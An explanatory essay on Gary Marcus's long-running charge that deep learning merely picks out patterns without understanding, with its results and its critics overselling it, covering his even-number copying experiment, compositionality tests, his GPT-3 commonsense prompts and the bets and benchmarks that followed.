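# Gary Marcus's charge that deep learning and its press coverage overstate machine understanding

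## What does Marcus say deep learning lacks?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Since 2012 he has criticized deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. He argues that it picks out patterns without understanding them, that researchers and journalists overstate its results, and that reliable AI will have to combine neural networks with an older kind of computing that follows explicit rules.

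Marcus came to AI from research on how children acquire language. In the 1980s some researchers proposed that a neural network could account for children's errors such as "goed" for "went" without any mental rule for the past tense. Marcus, then a student of the psychologist Steven Pinker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his dissertation that the evidence supported such a rule. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued more generally that human thought depends on rules that work like algebra. In November 2012, when deep learning was first making front-page news, he wrote in The New Yorker that it was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He thought it had no obvious way to draw logical inferences and no way to represent causes, and that it would struggle with abstract ideas such as "identical to". He quoted the passage and stood by it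 in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus.

A neural network is made of simple units that each hold a number. The units are joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Input units represent things like pixels or words, output units represent the answer, and hidden units sit in layers between them. A network with many of these layers is called deep. To train a network, engineers show it an example and compare its output with the correct one. An algorithm called back-propagation then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over thousands or millions of examples, the network learns to map inputs to outputs, so it can learn to tell a cat from a dog without anyone writing a rule for doing so.

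Symbol manipulation starts from a rule. Marcus explains it with school algebra in a second Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). If x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x is 14. The letters are variables, the plus sign is an operation, and letting y stand for 12 is a binding. Ordinary software consists of steps like these. A word processor, for example, copies a passage by the same procedure whatever the passage contains. It matters to Marcus that the rule works on any value, even one unlike those that came before.

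Marcus uses "understanding" to mean what he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call "deep understanding". *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes this as being able to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions about it: who, what, where, when, why and how. That takes concepts that carry over to new cases, still work when a question is reworded, and support conclusions the text doesn't state. This definition doesn't involve consciousness, and anyone can test for understanding by asking questions. Marcus also thinks understanding requires an internal model of the situation that changes as events unfold, which is a claim about mechanism and harder to check. In 2022 he judged that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language. He kept this view in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, allowing only that some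 people see a superficial understanding in machines.

### Copying even numbers

Much of the case rests on a small experiment that Marcus ran in 1997 and described again in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He trained three-layer networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The networks received the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and saw only even numbers during training. They learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

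In the 2020 paper Marcus sets out typical answers for numbers of four digits:

| Input | A person's answer | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (3) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (9) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (15) | 1111 | 1110 |

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit never had a target of 1. Whenever that unit produced anything above 0, back-propagation pushed it down, and no example ever pushed it up. The connections leading out of the last input unit learned nothing either. Back-propagation changes the weight of a connection by

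Δw = −η · δ · x

where x is the activity of the unit the connection starts from, δ is the error signal at the unit it leads to, and η is a small step size. For the last input unit x was 0 in every training example, so Δw was 0 every time, and those connections ended training with the arbitrary weights they had at the start. The other output units did learn to copy. But each learned through its own weights, and nothing passes the lesson from one to the next. Hence 1111 becomes 1110. Marcus tried more hidden units and more hidden layers, to no effect, which is what this account would lead one to expect.

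Marcus concluded more generally that the networks could interpolate, answering cases that lay among their training examples, but could not extrapolate to cases outside that range. He thinks language is full of cases that require extrapolation. For example, someone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" knows at once that "John pilked Mary the football" is also English, though the verb is new to them.

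People copy the experiment's odd numbers without trouble, but they may have had help from the way the digits are laid out. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that a network's input units and output units are separate spaces, and that there isn't necessarily a single correct way to match them. A person sees two rows of digits and lines them up from left to right, but the network has no rows to line up. The examples alone fit the rule "copy the first digits and end with 0" as well as they fit "copy everything".

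Many readers ridiculed the task, as Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, recount. These four researchers at University College London took it seriously and found it easy to solve. A plain one-layer network failed much as Marcus's had, with almost no error on even numbers and a squared error of 0.99 on odd ones, about the price of getting one digit wholly wrong. Four different changes each brought the error close to zero:

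- Swapping the codes, so that the number 0 stood for the digit 1 and the number 1 for the digit 0. The last input unit was then always on during training, and the network learned to use it. (They call this "at best a cheap hack".)
- Forcing the matrix of weights to be orthogonal, which in effect obliges everything in the input to reappear in the output.
- Convolution, a design in which one small set of weights slides along the input and serves every position in turn. Copying learned at the first digit then holds at the last.
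- Turning the binary digits into a single ordinary number before the learning began, which avoids the difficulty altogether.

Each time, the researchers supplied an assumption that the examples could not. So the experiment shows only that a network with no built-in tie between positions will not learn, from examples, a rule for a position where the examples never varied. Marcus drew a broader conclusion. He accepted that convolution solves this problem when an object keeps its identity as it moves, but denied that it was a general solution. Results from Mitchell and colleagues partly support him. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Yet a network they tested identified 86% of contradictions correctly, and only 78% after they swapped the two sentences. When they built the symmetry into the network, the swap made almost no difference.

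Thomas Dietterich, a founder of machine learning as a field, objected more radically that no method extrapolates. He argued that when a system seems to extrapolate from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, it has found a representation in which the two look alike and is only interpolating within it. Mitchell and colleagues answered with the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took twice as long as any Newton had known. Dietterich could reply that Newton's law is such a representation. If it is, the question becomes where a good representation comes from and whether training will find it.

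### The ten concerns of 2018

The 2018 paper lists ten concerns about deep learning, many of which Marcus traces to this one failure. Two of them are that deep learning needs enormous numbers of examples and that what it learns transfers poorly to new situations. To illustrate the first, he invents the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. One definition is enough for a person to say whether they have any schmisters because, he argues, people can represent relations between variables. By contrast, the image-recognition network that set off the boom of 2012 needed about a million pictures to learn about a thousand categories. The schmister example is now dated, because a present-day language model, a network trained to continue text, can learn the word from the same sentence, although only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

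For weak transfer he cites a game-playing program that failed once researchers moved its paddle, and a reading test. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with a collection of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They took a question, changed its key words, attached a false answer, turned the result into a statement and paid crowdworkers to fix the grammar. Then they put the statement at the end of the paragraph. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The extra sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models the mean score fell from 75% to 36%. (Marcus calls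 this accuracy; it is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

Some of that fall comes from the method, since for each question Jia and Liang kept whichever of up to five distractors hurt the model most. People's scores also fell under this method, from 92.6 to 79.5. In a fairer comparison, with one distractor picked at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged about 46. The models of 2017 often could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that merely shared words with it.

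Four more of Marcus's concerns are about structure and knowledge. Sentences have phrases nested inside other phrases, but the networks of the time treated a sentence as a string of words. A system that misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot infer who is leaving whom. Deep learning also had no ready way to use what people already know. For example, researchers had trained a network to predict from raw pixels how block towers fall, rather than giving it Newton's laws. Marcus and Davis had collected questions that require background knowledge, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried deep learning on them. Marcus was also concerned about causation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, and a network can learn this correlation without representing that growing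 up causes both. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) noted that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, was making a similar complaint at the time.

Current language models can handle the polyester salad example and everyday questions about cause and effect. But text is full of causal explanations, so good answers alone do not show whether a model represents causes or has learned how people write about them.

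Marcus's best evidence on structure was an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), by the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni. They built a toy language of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", each with a fixed sequence of actions as its meaning. When they trained networks on a random four-fifths of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best score on new commands such as "jump twice" was then 1.2%.

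"Turn left", under the same restriction, reached 90%, apparently because the action of turning left appears in many other commands, so the network had already seen it used in combination. Showing the network eight combined "jump" commands raised the score on the rest to 38%, and thirty-two raised it to 88%. These networks did generalise, but only gradually and according to similarity with commands they had seen, whereas someone who understands "twice" needs no further examples. Even networks that scored well made odd mistakes. One could "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

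A later review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), describes such results as what Marcus and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had conjectured. But *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simple networks can score well on the test without composing meanings in any interesting way, so a good score alone doesn't show that a network has this ability.

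Engineers would recognise the last four concerns. Networks are opaque, because nobody can read off what their millions of weights mean. Training presumes a stable world, and as a warning Marcus cited Google Flu Trends, a forecast based on search queries (not itself deep learning) that missed the peak of the 2013 flu season. A network's answers are mostly right but sometimes absurd. Vision systems have mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. And since no one can guarantee how a network will behave on unfamiliar data, it is hard to build into a larger system. Marcus was less sure about opacity than about the rest, and allowed that it might not matter in a robust, self-contained system. At the end of 2026, researchers can trace parts of what a network computes, but no one has a full account of how a large one arrives at its answers.

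### Objections, and a network that learned to compose

Despite these criticisms, Marcus still supports using deep learning. He had used it at Geometric Intelligence, the company he founded, which Uber later bought. At the end of the 2018 paper, he asks researchers to keep it as "one tool among many", valuable for classifying images and sounds where data are plentiful, and to combine it with symbolic systems for inference.

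Within two days Dietterich had called the article disappointing. He said that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings, and that deep-learning translation systems worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. In a tweet reproduced in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, he also objected to Marcus's treating the thousand image categories as a small, finite world. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook and one of deep learning's pioneers, agreed with Dietterich. According to Synced, he said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled.

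That was unfair to the paper, which does discuss learning without labels. Marcus expected such learning to still need a lot of data and to lack explicit variables. But LeCun's distinction turned out to matter a good deal. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, and they went on to do things that seemed far beyond the supervised classifiers of 2017.

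The dispute resumed that November, and Marcus replied in Nautilus. Dietterich had doubted that deep learning had any known limits. Marcus conceded that no one had proved any, but pointed to experimental evidence of weak reasoning, poor comprehension, and how easily small changes to an input fool a network. He also claimed that Lake and Baroni's results confirmed his own experiments from twenty years earlier.

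Lake and Baroni then produced the most serious counterexample in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They took a standard transformer, the design behind current language models, and changed its training without adding any symbolic machinery. Words ordinarily keep the same meaning throughout training, but here their meanings changed from one episode to the next. Each episode gave the network a few commands, their results, and a new command to carry out. Memorising the words was therefore useless, and the network had to work out each word from that episode's examples and combine it with the others. On the old "jump" test, it made errors 0.22% of the time, compared with 99.27% for the same design with ordinary training. Lake and Baroni also gave a made-up language to 25 people, who produced the strictly rule-following answer in 81% of cases,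 compared with 82% for the network.

It had an error rate of 100% on "jump"-style commands that called for longer outputs than it had practised and on three kinds of new sentence structure. It also could not produce an output symbol it had never seen, which is close to the original even-number problem. Preliminary tests of GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023 and now several generations old, left open whether that model could compose systematically. Lake and Baroni think their method succeeds when training has made the new puzzle resemble earlier puzzles, even if the items in it are new. This illustrates Dietterich's point well, since a task that requires extrapolation at the level of words may require only interpolation at the level of puzzles. Marcus could cite the same explanation as a description of the limit he found in 1997.

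Whether the success counts against him depends on a distinction he drew in *The Algebraic Mind*. As he summarises it in Nautilus, some neural networks have mechanisms that map onto operations over variables and others do not, and only those with such mechanisms captured the facts of language. A transformer that composes may belong to the first kind, though it would have learned these operations in training, whereas Marcus expected a designer to build them in. That would fit the 2001 book but be awkward for the 2018 paper, which argues that learning from examples keeps networks inside their training space. Settling the question would require looking inside the trained network for a mechanism that functions as a variable.

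## Do his tests show that language models do not understand?

Marcus and Davis could not look inside GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, so they judged it by what it wrote. OpenAI gave journalists access but kept putting them off, so a colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests for them. They reported the results in August 2020 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, and concluded that GPT-3 writes perfect English with "only the dimmest sense of what those words mean".

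GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a typical test was the opening of a short story that stopped where the next words required everyday knowledge. In one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but the lawyer also has a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit, where a bailiff led the way to the courtroom.

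### The 157 tests

Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists all 157 tests. They use only about 80 different prompts, because Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt at two settings. The settings differ mainly in "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, GPT-3 always takes the most probable next word, so it gives the same answer on every run. At 0.7, it sometimes picks a less probable word.

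Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well, keeping no record of them. The 45% success rate on the remaining prompts therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use. The results do show that people looking for absurd answers could find many of them.

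The essay makes GPT-3 look worse than the list does. It printed six failures, and for at least two of them the same prompt, run at the other setting, had produced an answer that Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For the table, GPT-3's other answer was to take it apart. In another story someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the printed continuation wanders off into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other run the cigarette butt simply got stuck in the glass. (The essay links to the full list, so nobody was hiding this.)

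The list also contains better evidence than the essay does. Marcus and Davis tried the juice story with four different additions and changed nothing else. At temperature zero, GPT-3's drinker ended up in hospital after bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers as successes. But when the addition was grape juice, the drinker died. Because GPT-3 had the drinker come to harm with every addition, its correct answer about bleach was no sign that it had taken the bleach into account. At the other setting it did worse. It said the juice with bleach "tastes OK", and in one run it had the grape juice make the drinker very sick a few days later.

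This fits the essay's explanation that GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because such words often follow sentences about being unable to smell a drink and drinking it anyway. A single glaring mistake can have many causes, but changing one word and finding that the answer doesn't reflect the change is much closer to an experiment. For this story, the result supports the charge against the GPT-3 of 2020.

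### The wording objection

The essay concludes from examples like these that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". This conclusion assumes that GPT-3 would have answered correctly if it had the relevant knowledge, and that people, who do have that knowledge, would not have written the same thing.

Critics disputed the first. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length that summer, argued that the model's output can prove that it has knowledge but never that it lacks it. OpenAI had trained the model to produce likely text, which need not be sensible. A story that dwells on a blocked nose and an odd addition to a drink is quite likely to end badly, so a model that knew the grape juice was harmless might still write that the drinker dies. Setting the temperature to zero can make this worse. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication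 crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that a prompt can then produce the same wrong answer every time, even if another sampling method would nearly always produce the right one.

Marcus and Davis anticipated this and supplied the counterexample themselves. They put the juice story inside a longer prompt, which explained that some actions have serious consequences and others are fine, and then offered a choice between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". GPT-3 chose "safe". They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, so nobody can rely on the answer. They could have added that a random guess between two options is right half the time. The essay reports no result for bleach with the same prompt, and without one the success proves little.

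Branwen and Marcus were measuring different things. Branwen wanted to know the best that GPT-3 could do with a good prompt. Marcus counts holding up under rewording as part of understanding, so for him an answer that changes with the wording counts against the model, however good its best answer is. That standard is reasonable, but a model can meet it partially, and unreliable knowledge doesn't justify the essay's conclusion that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. Branwen's rule is too lenient, because if no failure ever counts, nobody can show that a model lacks anything. A failure ought to count when a fair range of wordings all produce it, but Marcus and Davis were working through a borrowed account and were in no position to try that many.

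Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models for the firms that build them, tested the second assumption in 2022. It gave people some of the prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. Of fifteen people who finished the lawyer story, six chose the bathing suit and seven chose trousers. In another prompt, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and half the people wrote that the keys were no longer in the pub. When people completed lines such as "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", a third named an unexpected language, in one case Dothraki.

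Surge AI scored all this as a win for GPT-3, which is too generous. Many of these people were plainly joking. One wrote that the lawyer would probably end up in TMZ, a celebrity-gossip outlet, whereas nothing in GPT-3's version suggests that a bathing suit in court is odd. But the exercise shows that a strange continuation reveals little about understanding when the prompt contains no question.

### The same prompts two years later

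In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander put the six printed failures to a newer version of GPT-3 and described the results in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Four answers were now right. For example, the drinker takes a sip to see whether the grape juice ruins the taste, and the table loses its legs. Alexander gave half credit for the lawyer, who still wears the bathing suit, though GPT-3 now added that this would not normally be appropriate. The sixth answer, in a dialogue about buying a present, was wrong. Alexander argued that each failure Marcus finds disappears in the next model, within a year or two. He acknowledged that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, since a programmer could fix a very crude chatbot's blunders one by one without making it intelligent.

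Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granting that many of the examples had improved. But he argued that the important question was whether the "general phenomena" recurred, regardless of the particular strings, and he saw "zero qualitative change" in them. He offered to bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Davis had just made GPT-3 fail on his first attempt, despite using the popular trick of adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, and GPT-3 gave a series of reasoning steps that ended in the answer nine months.

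Davis and Marcus (2022) reran the whole set on a newer version of GPT-3 in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. They ran each of the 80 prompts once and reported 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The newer version went off topic less and made subtler errors, but it did worse on some prompts. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

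Alexander retested only failures, so he could not have found the frogs. The old score was bound to be zero, and the new one could only match or beat it. Even a model that had not changed might seem to improve. If it answered any prompt correctly 45% of the time, at random, it would get four or more of six retested failures right about one time in four. The true chance is lower, because real prompts differ in difficulty and one that has already failed is likely to be harder. Alexander's own results give more direct evidence of the problem, since two of his four successes, the table and the cigarette, were prompts that the GPT-3 of 2020 had already handled acceptably at its other setting.

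The full rerun avoids this trap, but it is too small to settle much. Across both years 111 of 237 tests succeeded, a rate of 0.47. If every test were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two years would be

√[0.47 × 0.53 × (1/157 + 1/80)] ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The observed gap of 5 points is 0.7 of that. With no real change, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up about half the time, and the results are compatible with anything from a 9-point decline to an 18-point improvement. The tests of 2020 were not independent either. Most were the same prompt run twice, which gives less information than two different prompts would. Counting them as 80 tests raises the standard error to about 8 points. Comparing the two years prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, as long as the grading stayed the same.

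It's not clear that Davis and Marcus graded the two models by the same standard. In 2020 they passed a story in which a paper napkin disintegrates in the lemonade and leaves sugar on the drinker's hands, but in 2022 they failed one in which the napkin falls apart and gets all over the drinker's shirt. The newer model also tended to add a paragraph of advice, and one silly suggestion there could cause an otherwise good answer to fail. So the tally supports neither their claim of "only a slight improvement" nor Alexander's more optimistic view.

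The juice stories are more informative because by 2022 the model's answers had begun to depend on what was in the glass. In the bleach story, the drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, and the answer included a warning that swallowing bleach can kill. With grape juice, the drink would "probably be fine". The model still got suntan lotion wrong, because it predicted that the lotion would have no effect.

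### After GPT-3

In 2023 a LessWrong user tried GPT-4 on the fifteen old prompts in Alexander's post. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Some readers suspected that the prompts were in its training data, since they had been public for years. One reader got equally good answers after rewording some of the prompts, but this is only weak evidence against that suspicion because the reader reworded just a couple.

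By then Marcus had a new example. He wrote that GPT-4 could not understand the word "third". In the same discussion, a reader showed that it could name the third item in a list of letters, but that it misidentified the third word of a sentence as "third" when it was "the". GPT-4 had learned at least something about the word, but applied it unreliably. Marcus's stronger complaint was that there was "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". He and Davis had made the same reply in 2020, and it doesn't depend on models continuing to fail any particular example.

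Davis kept testing newer models. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* runs to July 2025 and covers mathematics and science problems, metre and rhyme, and pictures of objects with unusual parts, but it lists no third run of the 2020 prompts. Any examiner sets new questions once everyone passes the old ones, though Alexander might call this moving the goalposts.

Models now match or nearly match people on everyday questions posed in text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, which its makers chose because ordinary people answered them better than the models of the day. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 81.9%, and the makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

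Progress on images took longer. Alexander's 2022 post grew out of a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators could not follow a complex description without an "actual internal world model". The bet was about compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a scene as the words specify. When someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model got at least three of five such scenes completely right, with ten attempts at each.

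DALL-E 2 produced none of the five scenes. Alexander declared victory after three months, based on results from Google's Imagen, but outside graders from Surge AI accepted only one scene. In January 2024 they accepted two from DALL-E 3. On the last day of the bet, ChatGPT 4o produced all five on the first try, and Branwen, as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* also reports that the same model failed a harder prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key.

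Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025) but denied that the result showed any mastery of compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, among them a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But he also reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That prompt was new, so memorising the old ones can't be the whole explanation. The model had some ability to combine elements in new ways, but it failed as the scenes became more complicated or the bodies stranger. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

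### Easy questions, every time

Few benchmarks check whether a model gets a question right every time, or still gets it right after a small change in the wording or content. At Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) checked both in *Humanity's First Exam*, which has 544 easy prompts in groups of four. Each group contains a question and close variants of it. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Like Marcus and Davis, the researchers looked for embarrassing failures, but they wrote down their rules for choosing questions. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to answer each original question wrongly at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd.

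The best five of eighteen models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, did best at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%.

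Some of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and so would a person. The gap is therefore not by itself evidence that the model lacks a concept. But it matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, and Marcus and Davis's practical complaint was that "you can never really trust what it says".

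Most of the errors now involve visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less there than with text. Only six of the 136 groups deal with common sense, physical reasoning or cause and effect, the main subjects of the 2020 prompts, perhaps because current models get few such questions wrong. With images, models are not just inconsistent but often fail on repeated tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about pictures that people can answer, and the best of eight models solved 65.6% of them even with three tries at each. It is doubtful that this counts as a failure to understand, since a person with poor eyesight may miscount mugs and still know what a mug is.

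Only the unreliability part of Marcus's 2020 charge therefore still holds, and models now fail much less often and mostly with pictures. The particular failures he cited no longer occur, and his claim about meaning holds up poorly by his own definition. On everyday questions in text, current models mostly apply concepts to new cases, cope with rewording and draw unstated conclusions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* objects that appearing to understand language does not mean understanding it as humans do. That may well be true, but it is a different standard from being able to answer a journalist's questions about a scene.

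Marcus can still say that these systems lack an internal model of the situation, however good their answers. No list of prompts can settle whether he is right, for a reason he gave in his 2025 reply to Alexander. Citing the psychologist John R. Anderson, he argued that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single answer rarely reveals much about the mechanism that produced it. He was talking about right answers, but the point applies equally to the wrong answers that led him and Davis to conclude that GPT-3 had no sense of the world.

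## Do researchers and the press oversell what AI understands?

Marcus and Davis read too much into GPT-3's mistakes, although Marcus criticizes his field for reading too much into machines' successes. He thinks researchers describe results in words that imply concepts the system doesn't have and make forecasts that go beyond their evidence, and that journalists pass both on to the public. These are separate charges, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

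### What the Atari system "realizes"

In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. In one of them, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good trick is to knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. The system began doing this, and according to a widely shared video, after 240 minutes of training it "realizes" that tunnelling is the most effective technique.

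Marcus replied in 2018 that the system had realised no such thing. He argued that it had learned what to do in particular situations on the screen without understanding what a wall or a tunnel was. Both accounts predict the same play in the ordinary game, so the video can't show which is right. Their predictions differ when the game changes slightly, such as when the paddle sits a little higher, because a player who knows what the paddle is for would still know it after the change.

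At Vicarious, a Californian AI company, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, had run tests of this kind. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's system, on standard Breakout and then made it play altered versions with no further training. They compared it with their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. Since their system received a list of objects instead of a raw picture, they also gave one version of A3C extra information about the objects. The average scores were:

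| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Marcus calls the mistake in the video overattribution, a term he takes from the study of animal behaviour. It means crediting a system with a concept when its behaviour has a narrower explanation. Researchers can detect it by changing something that wouldn't matter to anyone who had the concept and checking whether the behaviour continues.

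The experiment is less clear-cut than Marcus's summary of it. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so their results don't show how far its score fell, and its scores varied enormously from game to game. They tested a successor to the system in the video, and none of their changes involved a tunnel. Still, it is hard to credit A3C with the concept of a paddle if it scores so poorly when the paddle is moved a few pixels. Saying that the system "realizes" something went beyond what anyone had checked.

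Kansky and colleagues showed the same habit when they wrote that their own system was "aiming to deliberately cause positive rewards". They had better grounds, because the system had passed the transfer tests, but Marcus noted that it apparently could not learn many different games, as DeepMind's system could.

### From a result to a headline

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis call people's readiness to mistake a machine's performance for understanding the "gullibility gap". Human beings did not evolve to tell people from machines. They explain other people's behavior by beliefs and desires, and they do the same with computers. A person who can answer questions about a passage has nearly always understood it, but that inference is much less safe with a machine, because engineers may have built it for that one test.

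In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Marcus describes how the press covered one such result. In 2018 Microsoft announced an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". CNN's headline said computers were getting better than humans at reading. Newsweek's said robots were, and that this put millions of jobs at risk. Microsoft had tested the AI on the same collection of Wikipedia questions that Jia and Liang had used a year earlier, in which the answer is always a phrase in the paragraph.

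The essay uses a story about two children on a walk to show what such a test leaves out. Alexander sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it. Microsoft had built its system for questions like "Who went for a walk?", but it could not answer "Did Chloe see the cat?" because the story never states that she did.

Much of this exaggeration began with Microsoft. CNN went only a little further than the press release, though Newsweek made up the claims about robots and the threat to jobs. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) also treats the research community as a key source of hype as well as a victim of it.

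The essay tells readers to put six questions to any AI story:

- What did the system actually do, once the rhetoric is gone?
- How general is the result?
- Is there a demo where I can try my own examples?
- If the system beat humans, which humans, and by how much?
- How far does success at this task take us towards genuine AI?
- Would the system work on other data without a great deal of retraining?

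Asking the first question would have been enough to discredit Newsweek's headline. The fifth is the least useful, since people who disagree about a result usually also disagree about what genuine AI is. The third has become much easier to satisfy because anyone can now try a leading model, but trying a model doesn't show what was in its training data. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had been trained on, and called it "one more giant step for hype". His objection was about the science, and it was fair regardless of what the model could do.

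The extensive coverage of GPT-3 in 2020 fits Marcus's complaint less well than Newsweek's headline does. Some of it was credulous. The Guardian ran an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", which its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight attempts. But a headline in MIT Technology Review called GPT-3 "shockingly good—and completely mindless", a month before the same magazine published Marcus and Davis's attack. The Verge's headline described it as powerful but "still fighting its flaws". A few headlines can't establish what proportion of the coverage was sceptical, but they do show that it wasn't uniformly enthusiastic. Scepticism is easy to find in 2026 too. Dayen and Stoller (2026), in *Organized Money*, a podcast from The American Prospect, present AI as "part vaporware, part useful tool".

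### One-second tasks and radiologists

Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". Marcus answered that people understand sentences in under a second and machines could not, and that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle. Marcus had the stronger argument in 2018, but Ng's forecast now looks more premature than wrong. Models handle most everyday questions in text, though they still misread some pictures that a person understands at a glance.

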